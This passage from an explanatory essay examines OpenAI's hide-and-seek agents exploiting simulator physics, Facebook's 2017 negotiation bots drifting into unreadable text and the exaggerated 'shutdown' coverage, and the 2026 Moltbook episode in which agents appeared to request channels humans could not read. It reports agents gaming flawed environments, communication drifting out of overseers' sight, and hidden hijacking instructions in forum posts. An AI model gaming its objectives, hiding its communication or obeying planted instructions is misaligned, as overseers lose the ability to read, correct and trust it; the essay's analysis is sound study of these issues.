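On the day OpenAI published its results, it posted a clip of the seekers' own ramp trick, explaining that seekers who "run at a wall with a ramp at the right angle" can launch themselves upward. The technology site The Sociable embedded the post in its report. Doyle changed "the right angle" to "a right angle", which suggests 90 degrees, a figure OpenAI had not specified. OpenAI did not give a cause for the leap in the caption. It may come from the same imprecise handling of contact, with the simulator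 forcing apart bodies that have been driven into each other, or the slope may simply turn the seeker's speed into height. OpenAI's announcement that the agents had learned to "break our simulated physics" fits the vanishing ramps better than it fits surfing.

In early versions, according to Dharna and colleagues, the floor was endless. Hiders used their head start to pick up a wall and run backwards with it, keeping it between themselves and the seekers, and they always won. The researchers then enclosed the arena and added the penalty for going too far outside it. According to OpenAI's caption, as Packt Hub gives it, hiders without the penalty would take a box and run endlessly only "in rare cases". The two accounts may refer to different versions of the arena, one with no walls and one that agents could occasionally leave. The "wall" may well have been one of the long boxes.

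An endless floor would have spoiled the experiment even if the physics had no faults. A hider with a head start and a portable shield could run away and collect +1 at each of the 144 scoring steps, and a seeker that moved no faster could not stop it. The seekers would then have nothing new to learn, so the hiders would have no reason to build anything. A penalty of 10 for escaping cancels ten steps of successful hiding, so escape is not worthwhile.

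Baker and colleagues acknowledged these problems in the paper's discussion, where they also listed surfing and hiders running off behind boxes as cases of agents exploiting small inaccuracies in the design. They called for research into building environments that don't allow such behaviour. OpenAI didn't publish how often any of the four behaviours occurred, apart from the one remark about rare cases.

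### What the stages depended on

The paper's measurements of the six stages come from three training runs that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the chance events in a run. Three runs are enough to rule out a single lucky accident, but we can learn little from them about how reliably surfing would appear in thirty runs, or if another team used slightly different settings.

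Baker and colleagues repeated the training with less variety in the arenas, removing some of the randomness in features such as the number of players, the number and shape of the boxes, the starting positions and the walls. All six stages appeared with the full variety, but the number fell as they removed more of it, to only two in the most restricted case. Some of the strategies were also cruder, such as hiders running away with a box as a moving shield instead of building a fort. Box surfing therefore depended on varied arenas as well as on the scoring rule and the competition. Agents that always train in similar arenas can settle on a narrow solution that works there, and then neither side has much pressure to find a new strategy.

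The amount of experience used for each update also mattered. The standard batch held 64,000 fragments of play, each ten steps long, and with it the agents reached the ramp defence after 132.3 million games and 34 hours, a little later than the rounded figures in the table suggest. Halving the batch to 32,000 made training take longer but barely changed the number of games required. OpenAI reported that with batches of 16,000 and 8,000, the agents never reached the ramp defence within the number of games allowed. A smaller batch gives a noisier estimate of which actions helped, so training can easily miss a useful but rare move.

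The agents also stalled at stage 3, the use of ramps, when the researchers restricted the value function to what the agent itself could see. The ramp defence may be especially hard to learn this way, because a hider has to deal with the ramp at the start of the game, and the benefit is that seekers can't use it later, usually out of the hider's sight. Like the comparison of batch sizes, this test measured whether agents learned the ramp defence, so neither shows directly what surfing required. But if hiders never learn to lock ramps, seekers have little reason to try anything so elaborate.

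Baker told Benson that the agents played nearly 500 million games in five days, with about 4,000 running in parallel. On those figures, each parallel slot finished a game roughly every three and a half seconds.

To test whether competition produced this behaviour, the researchers also trained agents without opponents. They used count-based exploration, which tallies the situations an agent has encountered and rewards it for reaching uncommon ones. In the simplest version, the tally covered only the positions of the boxes, so the agent earned reward for moving them to new places. It did move them, but OpenAI described the result as seemingly undirected. When the tally covered everything the agents could observe, they handled objects even less purposefully. The comparison supports the claim that competition leads to forts and ramp use more readily than count-based exploration does. It is less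 persuasive as a general ranking of the two methods, since the researchers were looking for "human interpretable" behaviour, and people chose hide-and-seek because it rewards such behaviour.

A recent replication of part of the game suggests that the original agents needed so many games because they started with no knowledge. *AgentGarten* (2026), a technical report from the research group MirroS, describes a version with one hider and one seeker, both controlled by a model that had already learned about objects and tools from material on the web. The agents see the arena through generated images and act by writing short computer programs. After each round of five games, they write down lessons for the next round. Hiders built a shelter from panels by round 4, after at most 20 games, and seekers used a ramp to cross a wall by round 10, after at most 50.

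The abstract of *AgentGarten* contrasts a few rounds with the millions that conventional training needs, but the paper cautions against treating the numbers as a direct measure of efficiency. The 2019 agents had to discover that a ramp can be climbed, while the newer ones already knew this and had to work out how to do it from what they saw. One seeker fell short on its first leap, moved the ramp closer to the wall and tried again. *AgentGarten* singles out three behaviours, all of which a person might think of: rebuilding cover, carrying a ramp to a wall and correcting a failed jump. Surfing is not among them, but its absence doesn't mean much because there were so few games and the agents were controlled differently.

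### A different goal in a similar arena

In ordinary hide-and-seek the hiders walled themselves in, but when the players competed over food pellets instead, the hiders walled in the seekers.

The trap exploited a gap similar to the one in the ramp defence. The preparation-phase rule stopped the seekers from acting, but the hiders could still push them around like any other loose object. If the researchers had fixed the seekers in place, the hiders would have had to build around them where they stood or protect the food itself.

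The hiders pushed, placed and locked objects just as they did when building forts, without exploiting a fault in the physics or an odd rule of movement. This makes the behaviour a useful comparison with surfing, as it shows that agents can surprise their designers using only the expected actions. It also shows how much the forts in the main game depended on the reward. Hiders that lose points for being seen have reason to build a shelter around themselves, but if they lose points only when food is lost, it makes sense to confine the few seekers and leave the many pellets where they are.

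### Testing the skills elsewhere

To test whether the hiders' apparent skill at building forts would carry over to other tasks, Baker and colleagues designed five new ones and gave the trained agents a limited amount of further training on each. They compared these agents with agents that started with random parameters and with agents trained by count-based exploration.

Three of the tasks tested memory and the ability to keep track of objects. In object counting, the agent stays in one place while boxes move out of sight to the left or right, and it has to report how many went each way. In lock and return, it must find a box, lock it and go back to where it started. In sequential lock, which is harder, four boxes are spread over three rooms that have ramps but no doors, and the agent has to lock them in an order it can discover only by trying. The other two tasks involved building. In one,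 the agent places boxes on marked spots, and in the other it builds a shelter around a fixed cylinder.

The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better than both comparison groups on the lock and return, sequential lock and blueprint tasks. They did slightly worse on object counting than the agents trained by exploration. They had built shelters for hundreds of millions of games, but on shelter construction they ended up no better than agents with no earlier training and took a little longer to reach that level.

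The researchers' explanation was that the agents' skills were "entangled". A policy that builds a fort when seekers are present may have no separate routine for enclosing something, only a large set of responses to situations in the game. When the seekers are removed and a cylinder takes the hider's place, many of the cues for those responses are gone. Baker and colleagues suspected that the three small gains came from reusing the network's representations of objects and positions, which are easier to carry over than skills.

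Igor Mordatch, one of the researchers, told Quanta Magazine that the behaviour seemed humanlike but that the knowledge behind it might not be organised as it is in people. In the same article Marc Toussaint, a computer scientist at the University of Stuttgart who was not involved in the project, asked whether such work aims to fit agents to one niche, as evolution does, or to enable them to solve unfamiliar problems, as people and higher animals can. The results of the five tasks suggest that the agents had mostly been fitted to a niche. A seeker that surfs has learned, over some 380 million games, that a certain sequence of moves in this arena tends to bring a hider into view. The tests did not include surfing, but the results for shelters give little reason to think that the seeker had a general idea of vehicles or riding that it could have used elsewhere.

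## The view that the machines had escaped control

The most serious version of the idea that the machines had begun to escape control requires only that people lose the ability to follow what a system is doing, not that the machines be clever or hostile. The idea may otherwise look silly, because the hide-and-seek agents' skills barely carried over to other tasks, and Facebook's bots could only exchange messages and enter a division of books, hats and balls.

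Facebook's bots did escape control to some extent. They stopped writing readable English, and "we stopped those experiments", Lewis told Snopes. The strange text was apparently more than a breakdown, since a Facebook spokesperson reported that conversations like these sometimes still ended in a deal, according to Nextgov's *What an AI's Non-Human Language Actually Looks Like* (2017), reprinted from The Atlantic. But no one could simply translate them. "There aren't bilingual speakers of AI and human languages," Batra told Wilson (2017) in *AI Is Inventing Languages Humans Can't Understand*, published by Fast Co. Design. Batra also thought a single symbol might stand for a very complicated thought.

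People supervise a system partly by reading what it writes. A manager who reads the messages between two purchasing bots can see that they are about to order the wrong drug and step in. If training has turned those messages into strings of repeated words, the manager can understand only the finished order. The bots' scores may not reveal the problem, since unreadable messages can score just as well. TechSpective's *Facebook AI creates its own language in creepy preview* (2017), which also ran in Forbes, refers to killer computers in films but also contains a short version of this argument: if only the AI knows the language, people may be unable to determine why it acts as it does.

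Both laboratories described their results in words that support this view. In the blog post, Lewis and colleagues wrote that the agents "developed their own language for negotiating", and that they had added training on humanlike text "to prevent the algorithm from developing its own language". They also wrote that the bots could "think intelligently about what to say". OpenAI announced that its hide-and-seek agents had learned to "break our simulated physics". Anyone who took these phrases literally could conclude that Facebook's program would invent languages unless restrained and that OpenAI's program had broken the laws of its simulated world.

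The weakest part of the case is that the spokesperson said "sometimes" without giving a number. A pool of one book, one hat and three balls can be divided in only 16 ways, so two bots that entered divisions at random would match about once in 16 games. Unless the bots whose language had drifted did clearly better than that, their deals don't show that the odd text helped them agree.

### From a blog post to "Should We Stop It?"

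Facebook's blog post of 14 June 2017 mentions the drift in a single sentence near the end, to explain why one of the two bots stayed fixed. Within two days, LaFrance (2017) had made that sentence the subject of an article in The Atlantic, *Artificial Intelligence Developed Its Own Non-Human Language in Facebook Test*. She reported the facts much as Facebook had given them, but called the sentence "a buried line" that offered a glimpse of the future of language, and suggested that readers who felt no awe should watch Blade Runner. She also wrote that the bots were "not even close" to being evidence of the singularity, the imagined point at which machines' progress outruns human control.

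On 19 June, The Next Web's *Facebook's AI accidentally created its own language* (2017) added that the bots had deviated from "scripted norms" and created their language "without human input". Both phrases are misleading, because the bots had no script and had learned every word they used from people's conversations. Indian news reports repeated the phrases six weeks later.

LaFrance's second article, which Nextgov reprinted, came out on 20 June. Some readers of the first had found the idea terrifying and wanted to know what the language looked like, so she printed an exchange between two bots called Bob and Alice. Bob writes variations on "i can i i everything else", and Alice answers that balls "have zero to me", then repeats "to me" over and over. The Next Web's article contains the same exchange. Hardly any other drifted text has been published, and nearly every later report quoted part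 of this exchange.

Wilson's article appeared on 14 July under the full headline *AI Is Inventing Languages Humans Can't Understand. Should We Stop It?* A summary line that circulated with it said that Facebook's researchers had noticed their bots chattering in a new language, and "Then they stopped it." The final "it" could refer to the chatter or to the bots. In the article, Wilson wrote that Facebook had "opted to require its negotiation bots to speak in plain old English". He also interviewed Batra and Lewis, and his article became the main source for later writers.

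It also introduced some mistakes. Wilson called the two bots' contest a "generative adversarial network". That term refers to a different technique, in which one neural network produces imitations, such as fake photographs, and a second learns to tell them from the real thing. Neither of Facebook's bots judged whether the other's messages were genuine. Wilson also attributed the drift to "a mistake in programming", which suggests a fault in the code, although the code ran as written.

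Wilson misquoted Bob's opening words as "I can can I I everything else", with a second "can" that is not in The Atlantic's version. The extra word helps to show who copied from whom, because it reappears in several of the reports from late July and early August.

### How "stopped" became "panic"

The story might have ended there without a public quarrel between Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive. On 15 July, a day after Wilson's article, Musk told a meeting of American state governors that AI was an existential risk to civilisation. Zuckerberg answered on 24 July that people who "drum up these doomsday scenarios" were being pretty irresponsible. The next day Musk wrote on Twitter that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was limited. *How The Story Of Facebook "Shutting" Its AI After Bots Invent Own Language Unfolded* (Sneha, 2017), a reconstruction for the Indian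 fact-checking site BOOM, gives these dates. The quarrel had nothing to do with the negotiation bots, but it may have given editors a reason to return to an old story about Facebook and AI. The BBC made the same guess in an article reprinted by the Ghanaian radio station Citi FM, *The 'creepy Facebook AI' story that captivated the media* (2017).

The words "shut down" were in use by 28 July. Digital Journal's *Researchers shut down AI that invented its own language* drew on Wilson's article and was fairly cautious about the danger, noting that there was not enough evidence to tell whether invented languages could help machines "overrule their operators". The summaries published with the headline varied. In one, the researchers shut the system down when they realised that it was no longer using English. EEJournal's *Researchers shut down AI that invented its own language* (2017), dated 28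 July, gave the reason as "concerns we could lose control of AI", though nobody at Facebook had given that reason.

Other sites then added that the researchers were frightened. PC Gamer's *Facebook kills AI that invented its own language because English was slow* credited Digital Journal and explained what had "spooked the researchers", though Digital Journal had not described anyone as spooked. Further down, PC Gamer correctly reported that Facebook had acted because it wanted bots that could talk with people. BGR's *Facebook Engineers Panic, Pull Plug On AI* went furthest, opening with the damage that a "rogue" AI might do and presenting the bots as a lesson in how an artificial mind could turn against its creators.

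Sneha traced most of the Indian coverage to the news agency IANS, which had relied on a Tech Times report of 30 July. That report linked to an Inquisitr story of 29 July, which took the odd exchange from Wilson's article and tied it to Skynet, the murderous computer network in the Terminator films. Digital Journal had already used its headline on 28 July, so Inquisitr did not start the shutdown story, but it helped spread it to the news agencies.

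The Santiago Times printed a text that shares its wording with the Tech Times report, and its version of Bob's line has Wilson's extra "can". It reported that Facebook "had to pull the plug" because "things got out of hand", though the next sentence said the AI had not started shutting down computers around the world. Gadgets 360's *Facebook Shuts Down AI System After Bots Create Language Humans Can't Understand* added that the bots had "defied the provided codes" and forced Facebook to act, and it repeated The Next Web's "scripted norms". It also placed the incident "just days after" the quarrel between Musk and Zuckerberg, but the researchers had finished with those runs before 14 June, at least five weeks before Musk's tweet.

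The British papers followed. On 31 July, The Independent reported in *Facebook's artificial intelligence robots shut down after they start talking* (2017) that Facebook "has shut down two artificial intelligences", a wording preserved in an excerpt by Kirkpatrick (2017). The paper later changed the article's opening to say that Facebook had abandoned an experiment. The headline still includes "shut down", but the article now ends with a note that the programs "were not doing the work required" and that fear played no part.

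The Sun published the most alarming version, Beal and Jehring's *Facebook shuts off AI experiment where bots had spoken in their own language*, on 1 August 2017. They compared the events to The Terminator and wrote that researchers "pulled the plug when they realised what was happening". They quoted Kevin Warwick, a British professor of robotics, who warned that "this could be lethal" if such bots, especially military ones, could act physically. Near the end, they included Facebook's explanation that the bots' behaviour was "not what they set out to investigate".

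Corrections began almost at once, but some contained errors themselves. In *No, Facebook Did Not Panic and Shut Down an AI Program*, published on the technology site Gizmodo on 31 July, McKay (2017) compared the story's spread to a game of telephone but repeated Wilson's mistaken term "generative adversarial network". The BBC wrote that Facebook had programmed the bots to experiment with language to see how that affected their dominance, but Lewis and colleagues describe the project differently. The Register mocked the panic in *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots* but said the researchers had found and fixed "a software bug".

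The original story kept circulating after it was corrected. Fox News has BGR's article, Wehner's *Facebook engineers panic, pull plug on AI* (2017), on a page dated 26 September 2017, eight weeks after the first rebuttals. In July 2021 the fact-checking site Misbar was still responding to social media posts that paired the shutdown claim with pictures of sinister robots, in *Facebook Did Not Shut Down Chatbots Out of Panic* (2021).

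### The main claims against the record

| Claim | A typical version | What the record supports |
|---|---|---|
| Secret language | A language "only they understood" (Beal and Jehring) | The researchers had the full text and gave some of it to reporters. They could not be sure what it meant. |
| Panic | Something "spooked the researchers" (PC Gamer) | No account from the team describes fear, and Lewis denied any panic. |
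| Shutdown | Researchers "shut the system down" (EEJournal) | Partly true. The team stopped the runs in which the text drifted and carried on with the project. |
| Loss of control | "Things got out of hand" (The Santiago Times) | The researchers changed the training, and the later bots wrote English. |

"Obscure" would have been an accurate word for the bots' text, but "secret" implies that someone is hiding something. The researchers could inspect every channel the bots had, and the bots' training didn't reward them for hiding their meaning. It is harder to say how far the text counted as a language, and reporters had some excuse for calling it one because Facebook did so first.

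The evidence that the researchers didn't panic comes mostly from the researchers themselves, who had an interest in playing the matter down once the headlines appeared. But their statements in July are consistent with what Facebook did in June, when it disclosed the drift itself and publicly released the project's code on the same day. Facebook would probably not have done that if the program had just frightened its engineers.

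The claim that Facebook "shut down" the bots is the hardest of these to settle, because a training run is a program that someone starts and stops. When Sneha asked Wilson about it, he said that, as he understood it, Facebook had reprogrammed the bots, which "probably" meant shutting them down for a moment. Readers would naturally but wrongly infer that Facebook had ended the whole project, and had done so in an emergency.

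The researchers lost some of their ability to understand the system because they could not fully interpret the drifted text, but they could always stop it or change how it learned, and they did both. The Forbes article had called for close monitoring of AI systems and "some means of disabling" them. Facebook's team could already disable the bots, which had no means of resisting.

Warwick's warning was about other machines. In his example, two armed robots agree to attack, and they would be just as dangerous if they agreed in perfect English. The danger comes from giving them weapons without requiring a person's approval, though unreadable messages would make it harder to intervene in time. Warwick also called the exchange "the first recorded communication" of its kind and said many more had gone unrecorded, but he gave no evidence for the unrecorded cases. Igor Mordatch, who later worked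 on hide-and-seek, and Pieter Abbeel had already published research in March 2017 on bots that invent a language, as Sneha noted.

Many reports also stated that the new language was faster than English. Wilson wrote of "more speed and efficiency", and PC Gamer made the claim in a headline. Facebook released no measurements of speed, but the published exchange suggests that the language was slower. Alice's first message is about 20 words long, mostly repetitions of "to me", while the people who played the game averaged 7.6 words a turn.

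The worry about readability is harder to dismiss. Facebook went back to English because, as Lewis told Wilson, "our interest was having bots who could talk to people". Wilson found that Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Apple were also concentrating on speech between people and machines. Commercial interest therefore happened to favour text that people could follow. It might not do so where no customer reads the messages, as in Wilson's example of a phone talking to a refrigerator. Someone would then have to insist on readability solely so that people could supervise the machines.

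Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher who was about to join Carnegie Mellon University, told The Register that corporate laboratories were partly to blame for coverage like this. He accused them of promoting their results aggressively, in articles with "the look and feel of journalism" but little of its scepticism. Facebook's blog post partly supports his criticism, since LaFrance based her first article on its remark about the bots' own language, which does not appear in the paper. But journalists and editors, not Facebook, added the talk of danger, panic and pulling a plug.

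### Cheating and broken physics in the hide-and-seek coverage

OpenAI announced the hide-and-seek results on 17 September 2019, and the press mostly admired them. Engadget's *OpenAI experiment proves that even bots cheat at hide-and-seek* is typical. It explains how each team's new strategies pressed the other to adapt, and quotes Bowen Baker's comparison with the evolution of humans among competing organisms. It ends with his hope that such agents might one day solve problems that people can't. Engadget made minor errors in dating the use of ramps to 75 million games and the hiders' response to 85 million, apparently because it left out the first 25 million games, in which the hiders learned to build forts.

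The word "cheat" in the headline is an overstatement. Cheating means knowingly breaking a rule, as a child does by peeking while counting. The agents' only rules were the limits of the simulated world, and their reward depended only on whether the hiders were in view. A hider that pushed a ramp through a wall had found an action that the program allowed but its designers had not intended. OpenAI's phrase "break our simulated physics" encouraged the same misunderstanding.

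Claims that the hide-and-seek agents had gone rogue are scarce. The closest is in an article in The Sociable, whose writer reported that the AI was "breaking the simulated laws of physics" and asked readers to imagine such unpredictability in a war, or in an AI running on a quantum computer. The writer thought that the world had not reached "a Terminator scenario yet, but the technology exists". The writer described the results as "fascinating stuff" and was speculating about later systems, not accusing the hiders or seekers of defying OpenAI.

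Hide-and-seek caused much less alarm. This is a little odd, because getting past locked ramps and fort walls sounds more like an escape than a garbled conversation about balls does. The difference was probably in the presentation. OpenAI released short clips in which anyone could see a small figure riding a box, with captions explaining what was happening. Readers of the Facebook story saw a few lines of text that no one could explain with confidence, from runs that the researchers had stopped. OpenAI's researchers let the training continue, so the press also had no similar decision to report.

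### Moltbook and the return of the secret language

In early 2026 the 2017 story seemed to repeat itself on Moltbook, a discussion site much like Reddit where only AI agents may post and people can look on. Some agents appeared to be asking for encrypted channels that humans couldn't read. Kahn (2026) collected the reactions in a Fortune article dated 3 February, *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*. One technology site reported that an AI was urging others "to invent a secret language to avoid humans", and a science site wrote of a threatened "total purge" of humanity. Musk called the activity on Moltbook "the very early stages of the singularity".

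Batra told Kahn he felt he was watching "that same movie play out over and over again". He thought people want to find intention in behaviour that has an ordinary mechanical explanation, and that the reaction "tells us more about ourselves than the bots". But he was comparing the reactions to the two episodes, which had quite different causes.

Facebook's bots drifted because they were in training, and the score for each conversation changed how they wrote the next. The agents on Moltbook ran on large language models that had finished training. As Kahn explains, nothing the agents posted or read altered the models' parameters, so rewards could not make pleas for secrecy more likely. An agent could still repeat an idea from a post it had just read, since language models respond to the text they are given. Requests for privacy could therefore spread across the site by imitation.

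The models could imitate their training text, which includes a lot of science fiction about scheming machines and many messages in which people on sites like Reddit suggest moving to a private chat. A model playing a bot on a forum for bots is therefore likely to request a private channel. Batra said "we're hearing an echo of an echo of an echo" and pointed out that the training text no doubt also included news coverage of his own 2017 experiment. If it did, the exaggerated reports about Bob and Alice helped produce the posts that set off the new alarm.

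Some of the posts may not have come from agents acting on their own. Kahn reports that one researcher checked the three most widely shared screenshots about private communication. Two led back to human accounts marketing AI messaging apps, and the third showed a post that did not exist. Users could also tell their agents what to post, and Batra noted that nobody knew how often they did.

Kahn's summary of 2017 is accurate about the supposed shutdown, but he too writes that the bots' private language was "the most efficient way to negotiate", which Facebook never showed.

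Moltbook gave more practical cause for concern about control than the Facebook bots had. Many of its agents used OpenClaw, software that lets a language model operate programs on its owner's computer and act across the internet. With that access, an agent could do damage even if it was only imitating a plotting robot. One analysis found that 2.6 per cent of posts contained hidden instructions meant to hijack any agent that read them. The security firm Wiz found an unprotected database that exposed 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million API keys, the codes that let a program use a service in its owner's name. Batra, who now runs a company that builds AI agents, told Kahn that he would not put OpenClaw on any device holding personal data.

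## The view that this was routine research

Batra made the same complaint about the Moltbook coverage that he had made in 2017, when the shutdown stories were at their height. He, Lewis and several researchers outside Facebook thought nothing unusual had happened.

### The replies from Facebook's researchers

Facebook issued no statement about the stories, according to BOOM, so Batra answered them in a post on his own Facebook page. BOOM dates the post to 31 July 2017, but Business Standard's *Media coverage of Facebook AI malfunction irresponsible* (2017), which quotes the post most fully, puts it late on Tuesday (1 August). Batra called the coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible" but did not link to any of it, for fear of "continuing this cycle of quotes taken out of context".

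He objected most to the phrase "shutting down AI". He wrote that a researcher who analyses the reward and then changes an experiment's parameters has not unplugged anything. Otherwise, every AI researcher would be shutting down AI "every time they kill a job on a machine". By parameters he meant the experiment's settings, not the adjustable numbers inside the network. A job is a program running on a computer, and researchers stop jobs constantly, perhaps because a setting was wrong or because they have seen enough of the results.

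This is a good reply to anyone who treats the stopping itself as a sign of alarm. It doesn't show why the team stopped those particular runs, since a frightened researcher would have stopped them the same way. The evidence for the team's reasons is Lewis's explanation that they wanted bots that could talk to people, and the fact that the project continued.

Lewis told Snopes that the drift was "not important or particularly surprising" and that the team had dealt with it using "established techniques". When Snopes asked whether it was inherently dangerous to let AI systems develop their own languages, he said no. He said that modern systems often solve problems in ways that people find hard to interpret, but that they always pursue goals people gave them. That is true of the bots if "goals" means the points they were trained to win. But the team also wanted readable English, and the bots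 in the discarded runs did not pursue that.

Lewis's and Batra's statements are not fully independent. Snopes attributes to Lewis a passage about "unplugging" AI that matches Batra's post almost word for word, so either Lewis borrowed it or Snopes mixed up the two sources. There is also quite a lot of support from outside Facebook, which matters because the two statements are best treated as one account from one team.

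### Earlier agents that invented codes on purpose

Batra described the invention of languages by AI agents as a well-established field with publications "dating back decades". *Deal or No Deal?* had already cited two examples from 2017. Batra had co-authored one of them, a paper on bots that hold conversations about images, so he had good reason to find the drift unsurprising.

In the other example, *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations*, Mordatch and Abbeel (2017) put agents on a simulated plane with coloured landmarks. Each agent had a private goal, which might require another agent to go to a certain landmark, and all the agents shared one reward. At each step an agent could move and also send one of up to 20 symbols. The symbols had no meaning at the start, and the agents never saw any human text.

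Suppose only agent A receives the information that agent B should go to the red landmark. B will rarely get there by luck, but if A tends to send a certain symbol in this situation, B can learn to respond to it, and both earn more reward. Training then makes A more likely to send the symbol and B more likely to follow it. Mordatch and Abbeel also rewarded the agents for predicting one another's goals, which encouraged clearer messages. The agents developed separate symbols for landmarks, actions and other agents. They usually sent the symbol for "go" first, because the listener could start moving before it received the destination.

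Mordatch and Abbeel's references include research from 1995 on communication about space, so "decades" is fair, if only just.

OpenAI's agents also invented codes that the researchers did not want. *Learning to communicate*, a blog post from March 2017, describes agents that repeated a single symbol with gaps between repetitions, somewhat like Morse code. This was hard to decipher, so the researchers added a small penalty for each symbol and an incentive to finish quickly. The agents then developed a larger vocabulary.

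Other agents used one word for a whole instruction. With three agents, two actions and five landmarks, this takes 3 × 2 × 5 = 30 words, while separate words for each agent, action and landmark would take only 3 + 2 + 5 = 10. The researchers discouraged single-word instructions by giving more reward for words the agents had already used often. When agents referred to landmarks by position ("top-most") instead of colour, the researchers changed the coordinates the agents received.

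The best evidence for the routine view is that OpenAI had reported unwanted codes three months before Facebook's announcement and had responded much as Facebook did, by changing the training and running it again. OpenAI introduced these problems by remarking that all research projects have complications.

However, Mordatch and Abbeel wanted agents that had no language to invent one, while Facebook's bots started with English and were supposed to keep it. Mordatch and Abbeel's experiment makes it easier to believe that bots might drift away from a language they already have, but it doesn't test that.

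Ryan Lowe, then a doctoral student and an intern at OpenAI, told The Register that such codes were a "very general phenomenon" and "nothing to be concerned about", but his own plans suggest a more qualified view. OpenAI warned in the March post, which he co-wrote, that invented languages would become harder for people to interpret as they grew more complex. Lowe and Mordatch therefore intended to let the agents talk with English-speaking agents, so that people could translate the code. Kahn, who dismissed the 2017 headlines as misleading, also thinks future agents would quite likely develop codes that people struggle to monitor if they learned mainly by reinforcement and had to cooperate.

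### Bug, programming mistake or expected result

Reports that tried to reassure readers gave different explanations of what had gone wrong. The Register described a software bug and Wilson a mistake in programming, while Global News attributed the similar phrase "programming error" to Batra himself. Batra's post and Lewis's answers suggest instead that the cause was the reward, because the bots did what earned points and they earned none for writing English.

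A bug is normally a fault that makes code do something other than what the programmer wrote it to do. If Facebook's program had mistakenly credited Alice's books to Bob, for example, the team could have corrected the line of code and repeated the same experiment. Lewis and colleagues reported no such fault, and their two fixes changed the design of the training.

"Programming mistake" is a better description if it means that the researchers left something out when they designed the training. But the phrase appears to be Wilson's, since the words he quoted from Batra mention only the missing reward for English. Global News went further and wrote that the error gave the bots an incentive to develop a more efficient language, but failing to reward the bots for using English does not in itself reward them for abandoning it.

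Quartz wrote that the bots "did exactly what they were programmed to do", which was to haggle. This is close to what Batra and Lewis said, and it fits the published method best. But there is no record that anyone on the team predicted the drift, although people who knew the earlier research could have done so from the reward and the joint training. Lewis and colleagues wrote that they "found" it when they updated both bots, and Lewis called it unsurprising only afterwards. If they had been sure of it in advance, they would probably have kept one bot fixed from the start.

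Lewis's claim that the drift was not important is harder to accept. The team had required readable English all along, and they learned from the drift that scoring the bots on their deals would not ensure it. In the conclusion of the 2017 paper, he and his colleagues listed making messages more varied "without diverging from human language" as future work. His work with Yarats a year later was largely a response to this problem. He may have meant that the drift mattered less than the paper's main results, since he also told Snopes that the fuss had obscured rollouts, the team's planning method.

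### Hide-and-seek after Dota and StarCraft

The sceptics about hide-and-seek were responding to admiration rather than panic. In April 2019 a team of OpenAI's agents beat professional players at Dota 2, an online battle game. By October, DeepMind's AlphaStar ranked above 99.8 per cent of human players at the strategy game StarCraft II. Wojciech Jaśkowski, a computer scientist at the Swiss AI firm Nnaisense, asked in Quanta Magazine whether hide-and-seek could surprise anyone after these results. He was "rather skeptical about its usefulness" and saw "no groundbreaking methods here".

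He was right about the methods, and OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. Baker and colleagues wrote in their abstract that they had used standard reinforcement learning algorithms at scale, and OpenAI said that the algorithms and training infrastructure were the same ones its Dota team used. The researchers offered a proof of concept, showing what familiar methods could produce in a world with movable objects and simple rules.

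Mordatch replied that hide-and-seek gave the agents room to make tools of their own instead of just learning to win. He found it hard to imagine an agent trained on Dota or Go "jumping out of the game" to solve real-world tasks. His reply would be more convincing if the hide-and-seek agents had done better on the five other tasks the researchers gave them. Danny Lange of the video game company Unity Technologies, who had no part in the project, was much more impressed than Jaśkowski and wondered whether such agents might invent a ladder.

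Baker told Quanta that the agents were "so far from anything we would consider intelligent or sentient". Lipton had earlier told The Register that Facebook's bots were "just statistical models", no more sentient than "a bowl of noodles, or your shoes". Both remarks are a fair answer to comparisons with Skynet, but whether a program is sentient has little bearing on whether its designers can foresee what it will do. Lipton compared the bots to the models that Google uses to play board games, and such programs surprise people too. Quanta mentions one that won at shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, by moving its king to the middle of the board, which human players usually avoid.

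Baker said of box surfing, "We were not expecting that to happen, but it was exciting when it did." His colleagues at OpenAI had already trained the Dota agents with the same algorithms, but that experience did not enable OpenAI to predict surfing, which at least partly answers Jaśkowski's question.

In its announcement, OpenAI also wrote that agents "quite often" find unintended ways to exploit an environment. Its researchers could expect some exploit without knowing which, just as an experienced programmer expects a large new program to contain bugs without knowing where they are. That expectation is a reason to keep watching, but a designer can't tell from it which rule to change. If the researchers had stopped training at the ramp defence, where they expected the contest to end, they would not have learned that their arena allowed surfing.

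### The laboratories' share of the hype

Lipton thought the Facebook research was worth reporting, but he blamed the press for sensationalizing it. In a Guardian essay by Oscar Schwartz, quoted in the blog post *The unhinged discourse around AI*, he complained that "interesting-ish research" had turned into "sensationalized crap". Lipton's *The AI Misinformation Epidemic* lists common failings of such coverage, including confusing real technology with fiction and exaggerating how far neural networks resemble brains. He feared that voters and politicians who misunderstood machine learning could not regulate it sensibly. Nieman Lab, which reports on journalism, writes that social science research gives some support to complaints about AI coverage.

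Lipton thought most natural scientists would once have found the corporate laboratories' self-promotion "unbecoming". The Register added that Facebook had recently advertised for an editor to run campaigns about its advances in AI.

Some of the June 2017 coverage fits this description. AFP's *Facebook gives bots ability to negotiate, compromise* opened with an announcement by Facebook's researchers that they "had broken new ground". SiliconANGLE quoted the sentence "This breakthrough represents an important step" from Facebook's post, but the version on Facebook's engineering site begins with "This work" instead. Either Facebook toned down the sentence or SiliconANGLE misquoted it.

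OpenAI put more effort into presentation. Its hide-and-seek announcement credits an editor, a designer, a cover artist and four people for the video. The agents have oversized heads and wide smiles, partly to make them easy to observe, according to Quanta. OpenAI also suggested that competition between agents "may one day produce extremely complex and intelligent behavior". That claim is about the future, so it is compatible with Baker's modest view of the present agents, but people who saw only the announcement probably got a more exciting impression than he gave Quanta.

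In the laboratories' favour, most of the awkward facts about both experiments come from the laboratories themselves. Facebook disclosed the drift and its remedy in the same post that praised the bots. OpenAI's announcement includes the disappointing results on other tasks, the batch sizes at which training stalled, and clips of agents exploiting the simulator. OpenAI also released the evaluation tasks for others to use. Pure advertising would have omitted much of this. But the laboratories chose what to disclose, and Facebook did not say how many runs had drifted.

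Facebook also did less to correct the story than it had done to publicize the bots. It had announced them on a company site, but the public rebuttals came from Batra's personal page and Lewis's answers to reporters. Batra did not reply when BOOM emailed him further questions.

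## The view that the designers left something out

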